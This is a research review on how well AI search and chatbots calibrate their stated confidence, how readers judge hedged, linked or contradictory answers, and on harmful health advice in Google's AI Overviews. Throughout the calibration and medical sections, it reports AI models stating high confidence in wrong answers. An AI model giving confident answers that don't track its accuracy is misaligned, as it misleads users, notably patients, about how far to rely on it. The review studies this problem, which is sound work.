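*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit, reports stated confidence for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With clean evidence, the model was right on 89% of questions and its average confidence was 92%. With buried evidence, accuracy fell to 81%, but average confidence fell only to 88%. Expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the published groups, is about 0.05 with clean evidence and 0.10 with buried evidence.

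Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence of 90% or more for most of its answers. With clean evidence, 95% of those answers were right, almost exactly matching the stated confidence. Answers in the 80–89% range were right only 65% of the time, though there were just 20 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers at 90% or above, so its confidence figures are little help in deciding which answers to check.

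Calibration is far worse on very hard searches. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with search on 544 questions that require combining many obscure facts. GPT-5.5 was right on 35% and had a calibration error of 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 13% with an error of 72%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 10% with an error of 35%. If most of this error was overconfidence, Claude Opus 4.7 reported much lower confidence than the other two. Some models omitted confidence figures, which makes these results less precise.

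Even badly inflated confidence can be useful for comparing answers. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on searches for hard-to-find facts. When the models reported 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right, but below 70% confidence almost none were. The researchers then had one model try again whenever its confidence was low. This raised its accuracy from 34% to 52%, with fewer than four attempts per question on average. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 48%. The models had instructions never to say that they couldn't find an answer, which may have contributed to their overconfidence.

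None of these three studies compares the same model with and without search. Their calibration results differ widely, which fits Moore's finding that difficulty matters, so a fair test has to use the same questions in both conditions.

### The experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would control what the model reads. Researchers would give a current model the same questions under several conditions:

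- no search
- the extracts that its own search returned
- extracts on the right subject that don't help to answer the question
- extracts that support a wrong answer
- one supporting extract, three copies of it, or three independent ones

They would store the extracts and reuse them across runs, so that changes to the web couldn't affect the comparison. For each answer, they would record whether it was right, the stated confidence, the agreement among repeated runs, and how sure the wording sounded to readers.

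Comparing no search with real search would show the overall effect on calibration. The unhelpful extracts would test directly whether searching inflates confidence, because confidence shouldn't rise if accuracy doesn't. Three copies of an extract should raise confidence no more than one does. If real search improved calibration overall but unhelpful or copied extracts still raised confidence, both sides would be partly right.

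The test would need many questions, because errors are rare when search works well. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield only about 100 wrong answers. Researchers would also need to report results for easy and hard questions separately, since underconfidence on easy questions could cancel out overconfidence on hard ones in an average.

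## Whether readers notice doubt, error and contradiction

Hedges, links and multiple answers help only if they lead readers to doubt the answers that are wrong. Suppose an AI search system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a reader accepts them all. After the company adds a warning, the reader rejects 20. If the reader picks those 20 at random, about 18 will be right and two wrong, so 10% of the accepted answers are still wrong. If the warning leads the reader to reject eight of the ten wrong answers, only two of the 80 accepted answers are wrong. The reader has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones only in the second case, but a survey of trust would show the same drop in both. Several well-known experiments measured only trust, so their results don't show whether readers got better at spotting wrong answers.

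### What readers can tell from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, usually, its explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge by the text.

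When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the experiment shows that a model's internal confidence can contain useful information about its likely errors that readers can't get from its explanations.

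Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would have guessed too high. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right.

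In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a level of confidence. Readers gave lower estimates when the wording was doubtful. They gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

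The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in that subset. This supports the case for voicing doubt, but it is a simulation from selected ratings, not a test of a system whose wording matches its confidence.

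The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched subset. Readers could recognise a doubtful answer but usually did not have a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Search users are better placed because they can open another page or ask a pharmacist.

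### Links and coloured warnings

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested features of the search page. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity.

Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 800. One group saw plain AI answers without links, and each of the other five saw the same text with one change. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. The trust score is the average of these five ratings. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each of the five groups with the plain-answer group.

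| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured uncertainty highlights | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All of these effects are small. Li and Aral's conclusion that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is based on a difference of 0.04 points, which was not significant in their follow-up test. The difference in willingness to share was more robust.

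To test whether link quality matters, the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers with a bad one. In five of the nine answers the bad link was broken, and in two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with a bad link, a difference within the range of chance. The group with links clicked only about once more for every three answers than the group without them, so few participants can have found the bad links. The links seem to have raised trust mainly because they were present.

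Links raised trust even in an answer whose mistake was evident from the source it cited. The answer, about fighting inflation, recommended some measures that governments use against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

The highlights were meant to show how certain the system was, but Li and Aral added them by hand. They coloured a statement green if a valid source supported it and orange if they found conflicting evidence online. The experiment therefore tested how participants reacted to highlights based on web evidence, not on a model's internal confidence.

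Participants in this group saw some answers with both colours and others with orange alone. Li and Aral write that highlighting lowered trust in both versions, but the published averages suggest that it did so only when orange appeared alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If each version made up about half of the ratings, the average drop of 0.16 points means that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and both colours together had almost no effect. No group saw green alone, so the experiment didn't test the effect of highlighting only high confidence.

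The study also cannot show whether the highlights helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because Li and Aral measured trust in the answers but did not grade them all for accuracy. They noticed errors in two answers, on inflation and vaccines, and the highlights lowered trust in both. But the highlights also lowered trust in the answers on tax, health care and climate change, in which Li and Aral reported no errors.

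### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know the proportion. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

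| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible.

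Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. This doesn't conflict with Li and Aral's finding that bad links raise trust as much as good ones, because the links in this experiment were all real and mostly led to accurate pages. When Theta was wrong, however, links still raised people's average confidence in the answers they submitted from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

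The best display depends on how accurate the system is. In this experiment, links without an explanation led to the highest share of correct answers, 53%, compared with 51% for links with an explanation. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 91% of the time, as Oumi found AI Overviews to be, they would get about 70% right with links only and 75% with both. Someone who accepted every answer would get 91% right, so when a system is usually right, readers can lose more than they gain by rejecting its answers without good reason.

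Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link submitted the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this gap may reflect other differences between people who check links and people who don't.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with these self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some readers therefore noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answers. There were only three such explanations, so part of the difference could come from the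 questions.

### Contradictions between runs

A reader who asks a question only once can't tell whether the system answers it consistently, because finding a contradiction between runs requires comparing their answers. Asking again may not reveal the inconsistency either. If a system answers "usually safe" in 70% of runs and "not recommended" in the other 30%, three independent runs will all agree 37% of the time, and five will all agree 17% of the time. Repeating the question in the same conversation isn't an independent check, because the earlier answer is part of the model's input for the next one.

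A search company could make the extra runs itself and show the results. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested a version of this idea in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* with 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students. For one question, each participant saw a single response from GPT-4, ten responses, and another ten with similar sentences marked in colour. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they had asked the model the question ten separate times.

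Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between one response and ten, though 19 people are too few to rule out an effect. In interviews, participants interpreted disagreement differently. One, who had seen conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, took the differing responses as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable".

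That second reaction may be reasonable. Several people contributed to the invention of the light bulb, so ten responses could contain more correct information than one. But the same reaction to the ibuprofen answers would be dangerous. A participant who had asked for advice on work-life balance liked having ten responses because there was always something to approve of. A patient who wanted to take ibuprofen could likewise pick out the answers that allow it.

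Agreement between answers can also mislead readers. A participant who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn saw the same main answer ten times and concluded that the model probably had a reliable source. In the logic puzzle, the question is who has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, so following the majority would have led to the wrong answer.

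### When all the advice is wrong

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, The Next Web, July 2026) reports that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), but they don't all describe the same people. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from one experiment with 310 participants, the accuracy figures combine several experiments, and the confidence figures come from another experiment.

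Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments so that the AI's advice would be wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, which they expected to be largely missing from online text. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these details wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the other four, they saw one of three wrong answers that the researchers had recorded in advance.

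Accuracy was therefore bound to fall if people followed the advice, and the 9% isn't an estimate of how accurate people are with AI search. Three newer models got most of the film questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments also can't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because participants almost never received a right one. If a system is usually right, it would often be sensible to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would do so to the same extent with such a system.

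In the experiments, people rarely recognised a wrong answer as a reason to hold back. People without AI got about 27% of the questions right, so besides filling gaps in knowledge, the advice must have led many people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. It is unclear how much the AI label mattered, since no group received the same wrong answers from a person or an ordinary web page.

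The last experiment is closest to an AI Overview, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. With the advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. They fell from 39% to 7% when participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". Under these payments, participants with the AI advice were right on 14% of questions and wrong on about 79%, so they lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than one cent for those without it.

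People may become more careful after noticing an AI system's error. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. About half of those who used language models said that their experience of such errors hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some said they trusted the models less when the answer mattered more. These results are self-reported, and people can't learn to be careful from errors they don't notice. In the survey, 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered such an error.

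### A test on a live search product

Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on their own products, and they doubt that the companies would publish the results. A decisive test would use real searches with answers that graders can check, and would randomly vary what people see:

- the answer with its links, as now
- the same answer with hedges on the claims that change between runs
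- the same answer with equally many hedges in random places
- the same answer with a note of any conflicting answer from other runs

Comparing the random hedges with the well-placed ones would test whether hedges help readers tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them trust all answers less. If the random hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers as much as the well-placed ones did, readers would only be reacting to the presence of doubt. The company would have to exclude questions where a misplaced hedge could do harm, such as those about medicines.

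After a small share of searches, the product would ask people what they had concluded and how sure they were. Graders who didn't know which display each person had seen would then check the answers. The main results would be the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they accepted, reported separately. The company should also record how often people opened a page or searched again, but this can't replace asking people what they concluded, because many of Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link and still submitted the wrong answer.

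People may also check sources more often when a researcher is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while talking through their reasoning on a video call. They checked sources in 64% of the tasks where ChatGPT gave them, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

Like the calibration experiment described earlier, this test would have to be large. If a display cut acceptance of wrong answers from 75% to 65%, the company would need about 325 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 91% of answers are correct, finding that many wrong ones would mean grading about 3,600 searches per display.

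It would also have to run for weeks, since a new display may get attention only at first. In Li and Aral's experiment, people shown links spent more time on the first three answers than the other groups did, but the difference had shrunk by the end of the nine answers.

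## Effects on people with health questions

A parent who searches Google can get two conflicting answers on the same page. Google may show an AI Overview above the ordinary results, along with a featured snippet, an older feature that quotes a short passage from one web page. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, using 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy from a public collection of real Bing searches.

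An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions, a featured snippet for 33%, and both for 22%, or roughly 330 questions. When both appeared, their information was inconsistent a third of the time. For the text that Google highlights, the share was 41%.

The two features are different systems, so comparing them doesn't measure how much AI Overviews change between runs or show which answer was right. If every inconsistency were a true contradiction, at most one answer in each of those pairs could be right, and the two features' average accuracy on these pages could be at most about 83%. But in some pairs both answers may have been right, for babies of different ages.

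Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. The other 89% of overviews weren't necessarily unsafe, because many questions about babies don't need a safeguard. Among the most frequently cited websites, those of low or medium credibility received nearly half of the citations. Hu and colleagues found no evidence that AI Overviews match the slant of a question, for example by answering "is it safe" and "is it unsafe" differently.

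Many people seem not to check the health information they find online with a doctor. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of pregnant women in which over 80% said online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, but only 42% had checked it with a doctor.

### The Guardian's investigation

For an investigation published in January 2026, the Guardian showed AI Overviews on health to charities, medical experts and patient groups. Search Engine Journal's report on the findings describes several of their objections. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another summary listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said that some summaries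 on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned many numbers that did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The British Liver Trust, a charity, had noticed misleading answers to this question in early 2025. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so a wrong "normal" range could persuade a seriously ill person that they are healthy.

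Google disputed the findings. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the company said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". It defended the pancreatic cancer summary, which cited Johns Hopkins University among other sources. Google said advice on fatty foods depends on the patient and that the summary went on to discuss different types of fat.

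Part of this dispute is about what counts as a wrong answer. If Google is right that the advice varies between patients, the summary may have been accurate for some readers and harmful to others, like the two ibuprofen answers. However, the phrase "in many instances" does not rule out errors in the rest. The Guardian's examples don't show how common such errors are, because it reported cases that experts objected to, not a random sample.

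The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, also complained that repeating the same search changed the summary. Search Engine Journal points out that this makes it harder to search again and verify what someone saw. It also weakens one of Google's objections, that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. If the text changes with each search, a screenshot may be the only record outside Google of what a patient read.

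Google also told the Guardian that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. The audit by Hu and colleagues makes that less reassuring. If the inconsistencies it found between the two features were true contradictions, and the features were equally accurate, each could be right at most 83% of the time.

### Withdrawn summaries and hidden disclaimers

After the investigation, Google removed the AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo checked both searches and found no AI Overview (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*). But The Independent reported that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced one. Google said it was reviewing those too.

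Google's removal of summaries therefore protected only people who searched with the same words. To withhold summaries reliably, Google would have to recognise every way of asking about a subject. Correcting the text has a similar weakness. When Tom's Guide searched for vaginal cancer symptoms after the investigation, the summary described the pap test correctly, but it might not if the search were repeated or reworded.

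A later Guardian report, republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that Google showed no disclaimer when a health summary first appeared. Readers saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and reached the end of the longer text. It was in smaller, lighter type and included advice to consult a professional for medical guidance and a warning that the answer might include mistakes.

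Google didn't deny this, but said that the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention when appropriate. The 11% that Hu and colleagues found seems infrequent, but both statements can be true if most questions about babies and pregnancy don't call for such advice, or if Google has changed the feature since the audit.

Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wants the disclaimer at the top, in the same size type as the answer, so that people stop and ask whether the advice applies to them. That would at least ensure that they see it, but the experiments described below give little reason to expect a general warning to have much effect on what they do.

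### The case for withholding answers

The argument for showing no AI summary on some health questions is that a wrong one can do serious harm and is hard for the reader to spot. In the Irish Examiner's article, Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, says that a summary at the top of the page feels like a complete answer and discourages further searching. Sharma adds that the summaries often mix correct and incorrect information, and that only people who already know the subject can tell which is which. The British Liver Trust called the removal of the liver test summaries "excellent news".

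Without the summary, a reader would still have the ordinary results, including pages that specialists wrote, but summaries can draw people away from those pages. In *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, McPhee (2026) reports that AI summaries of health searches are taking traffic from charities' websites.

The non-profit Common Sense Media has complained that Google's AI search features mishandle questions about mental health crises, among other problems. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the group made more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated the features an "unacceptable risk" for children. Google replied that the test used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", according to McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*. That objection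 matters more for estimating how often children see bad answers than for deciding whether to withhold summaries from people in crisis, because even a rare bad answer could be disastrous.

Other proposals would keep the summaries but regulate them. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that regulators should treat AI search results as health communication, with standards for transparency, accuracy and accountability. In the UK, 115 health charities and other organisations have signed an open letter about misinformation in AI health answers, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

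Withholding answers also deprives people of benefits. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) is mainly about the dangers, but it lists several benefits: explanations in plain language, help at any hour, and better access for people who face language or literacy barriers. Those people may get little from a hospital page written for other readers.

If health summaries were right 91% of the time, as Oumi found for short factual questions, removing 100 of them would take away 91 right answers and nine wrong ones. Without a replacement, removing them would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than ten times as much harm as a right one did good. That seems plausible for a false all-clear on a liver test, but not for a wrong explanation of a word in a medical letter.

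Whatever replaced an AI Overview might not be better. A featured snippet could move to the top of the page. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, snippets contained safeguards even less often than AI Overviews and linked to commercial sites more often.

### The same question about back pain, three times

In the Guardian's examples, the wording and sources of a summary changed between searches. It is harder to measure whether the medical advice changes too. Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, using nine questions about sciatica and related back pain, such as whether patients should have a scan in the first weeks. They chose questions on which clinical guidelines largely agree and asked each chatbot every question three times, in a new chat each time.

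The median overlap in wording between answers to the same question ranged from 26% to 68%, depending on the chatbot. Two trained reviewers then graded each answer's recommendation as "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain". The table shows how well each reviewer's grades for the three answers agreed, measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows how often each chatbot's usual recommendation matched the guidelines.

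| Chatbot | Kappa, reviewer 1 | Kappa, reviewer 2 | Matched guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 33% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.70 | 33% |
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Copilot | 1.00 | 0.89 | 44% |
| Gemini | 0.76 | 0.74 | 63% |
| Perplexity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 67% |

Rossettini and colleagues treat the kappa figures as a check on the reviewers. But the reviewers graded three different texts, so high agreement also means that the chatbot mostly gave the same advice each time in different words. A measure based on word overlap would have made these chatbots look far less consistent than they were.

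Consistent advice was often wrong. ChatGPT-3.5 was among the most consistent chatbots but matched the guidelines on only three of nine questions. All six chatbots recommended exercise more strongly than the guidelines, which say only that patients could try it. The guidelines advise against cannabis, but five chatbots gave uncertain answers about it and Gemini gave none.

The two reviewers, both specialists with five hours of training in the grading scheme, didn't always take the same advice from the same answers. For ChatGPT-4o, the kappa between them was only 0.54. Two patients could probably also read the same text differently.

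The accuracy figures are weak evidence about current products, because the chatbots date from April 2024 and there were only nine questions. The difference between wording and advice is more likely to apply to current products. It is consistent with the July 2026 audit by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, in which answers to health questions were no more stable than answers to product questions, judged by the items they listed. However, that audit didn't check whether the advice changed.

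### Stated confidence on medical questions

Models also tend to report high confidence in wrong medical answers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical education, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

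| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but among the worst calibrated. It was wrong on 9.6% of the questions, so claiming complete certainty every time would have given it a calibration error of 0.096. Its actual error was 0.094. Since Boie and colleagues describe the model as overconfident, it probably reported close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer, which would barely help a user find the wrong ones.

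Calibration also varied by subject. The average error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Some of this error is chance, because with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would typically show an error of at least 0.02. Chance can't explain such a wide gap between the two subjects, but harder or more ambiguous questions might.

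A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of 0.10 because it is too cautious. Boie and colleagues incorrectly write that an error of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. Gemini 2.5 had an error close to 0.10, but fewer than one in ten of its answers were wrong, confident or not.

A radiology study looked at stated confidence only in answers with serious errors. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 real scan reports. Each model answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them.

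Of the graded answers, 131 contained clinically significant misinformation. Grok 4 gave a confidence of 8 or more for 100% of its errors of this kind, GPT-4o mini for 93.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%. A rule to send every answer with a confidence below 8 to a doctor would therefore have caught none of Grok 4's serious errors and more than a third of Claude's. Whether that rule is practical also depends on how many good answers it would send to the doctor.

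High confidence in errors, which Shin and colleagues call a "calibration deficit", doesn't by itself show poor calibration. Grok 4 was right on about 95% of the questions, so a confidence of 9 or 10 for every answer would have been roughly right on average. It failed more clearly at discrimination, since its confidence did not drop on its most dangerous answers.

The study resembles AI search more closely than an exam does, because the models were given a document to work from. They did best when they could restate it. Of their answers about medical terms, 98% were accurate, compared with 82% of answers about how certain a diagnosis was. The patient details raised the odds of a failure by 11%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Critics of the liver test summaries wanted answers that account for age, sex and ethnicity, but this study suggests that giving a model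 such details doesn't ensure that it uses them well.

All of these models are now old. Newer models are more accurate, which leaves less room for overconfidence on average, but only tests on current models can show how confident they are when they are wrong. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that AI still almost never answers "we don't know" to health questions, even when the evidence is thin. McNeil founded Metafact, a company that offers an alternative to such answers, so this is partly a competitor's view.

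### How people judge medical answers

When a wrong answer sounds sure, its effect depends on whether the patient notices the error. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had generated the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

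Participants couldn't reliably tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the harmful advice in them or to seek medical attention they didn't need. Accuracy had some effect on the ratings, since only the high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on most measures.

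*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) showed 1,502 American adults the same advice, attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and found that they considered it more credible when it was attributed to the human nurse. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source. All the advice was meant to be accurate, but participants rated it lower when it was surprising, for example when it told a patient with chest discomfort to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Surprise lowered ratings more for chest pain than for a question about diet. Readers who judge advice by how plausible it sounds will reject some accurate advice because it is surprising, and will also believe errors that sound plausible.

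### Tentative wording and disclaimers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) tested whether cautious wording helps. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The set contained ten accurate answers and five inaccurate ones. Some sounded confident and others tentative, and seven had a disclaimer. The table shows how confident the chatbot seemed to participants on a seven-point scale, averaged from the published scores for each answer.

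| | Worded confidently | Worded tentatively |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate answers | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The tentative wording had almost no effect on how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded. Their ratings depended instead on whether the advice was right. Participants' opinion of the advice may have affected how they judged its tone.

The hedges were also weak. A person with a headache and disturbed vision received the answer that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". This counted as tentative, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a plain "I am not sure" did lower people's estimates that an answer was right. The two results are compatible if readers respond to an open admission of doubt but overlook a "probably" in the middle of a sentence.

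Participants were fairly good at spotting the wrong advice. On average, 75% agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Grouping the published responses into agree, neutral and disagree gives an AUROC of about 0.78, well above the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for readers of ordinary explanations. The errors may have been easier to see. One answer was that a person with worsening heartburn should ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", and only 11% thought this was accurate. The headache answer was subtler, and 36% thought it was accurate.

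The disclaimers had no clear effect. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for an accurate answer about a rash to 89% for wrong advice about heartburn. The medical problem and the quality of the advice probably explain more of that range than the disclaimers do. These answers can't be compared with the eight without a disclaimer, because the published percentages for those eight can't all be right. For one of them, the percentages add up to at most 78%.

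The study's design limits what these results can show. Accuracy, tone and disclaimers didn't vary independently, so their effects are hard to separate. Everyone saw the answers in the same order and may have become more suspicious along the way. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, and didn't check beforehand that the tentative answers sounded tentative. The study gives reason to doubt that mild hedges and standard disclaimers protect patients, but it doesn't rule out that better ones would.

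### People who depend on AI

Some people may be worse than others at noticing errors. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, ran two experiments, one with 338 college students and one with 563 online workers. Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o. Half saw a faithful version, and the other half saw one in which the researchers had introduced errors in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. A separate questionnaire measured how much they usually relied on AI.

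People trusted the faithful versions more, but the difference was smaller among those who said they depended more on AI. For each extra point on the five-point dependence scale, the difference in trust shrank by about 0.40 points among the students and 0.46 among the online workers. For an online worker of average dependence, the difference was only 0.20 points. According to the fitted model, it would disappear for someone less than half a point above average, even with the correct text alongside.

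The study doesn't show that using AI makes people less critical, because the researchers could randomly assign the errors but not participants' dependence on AI. Less critical people may come to depend on it more. Careless answering could also produce the pattern, since someone who agrees with every statement will score high on both dependence and trust whatever the text contains. Ahmed and colleagues found very few people who gave the same response throughout, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out milder carelessness.

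The trust measures may also have hidden some of the participants' ability to spot errors. In the second experiment, two of the four trust statements were about AI in general, such as "I trust AI tools", and a person could agree with them even after noticing all six errors in a set of discharge instructions. In the first experiment, the trust and dependence scales overlapped so much that they may not have measured different things.

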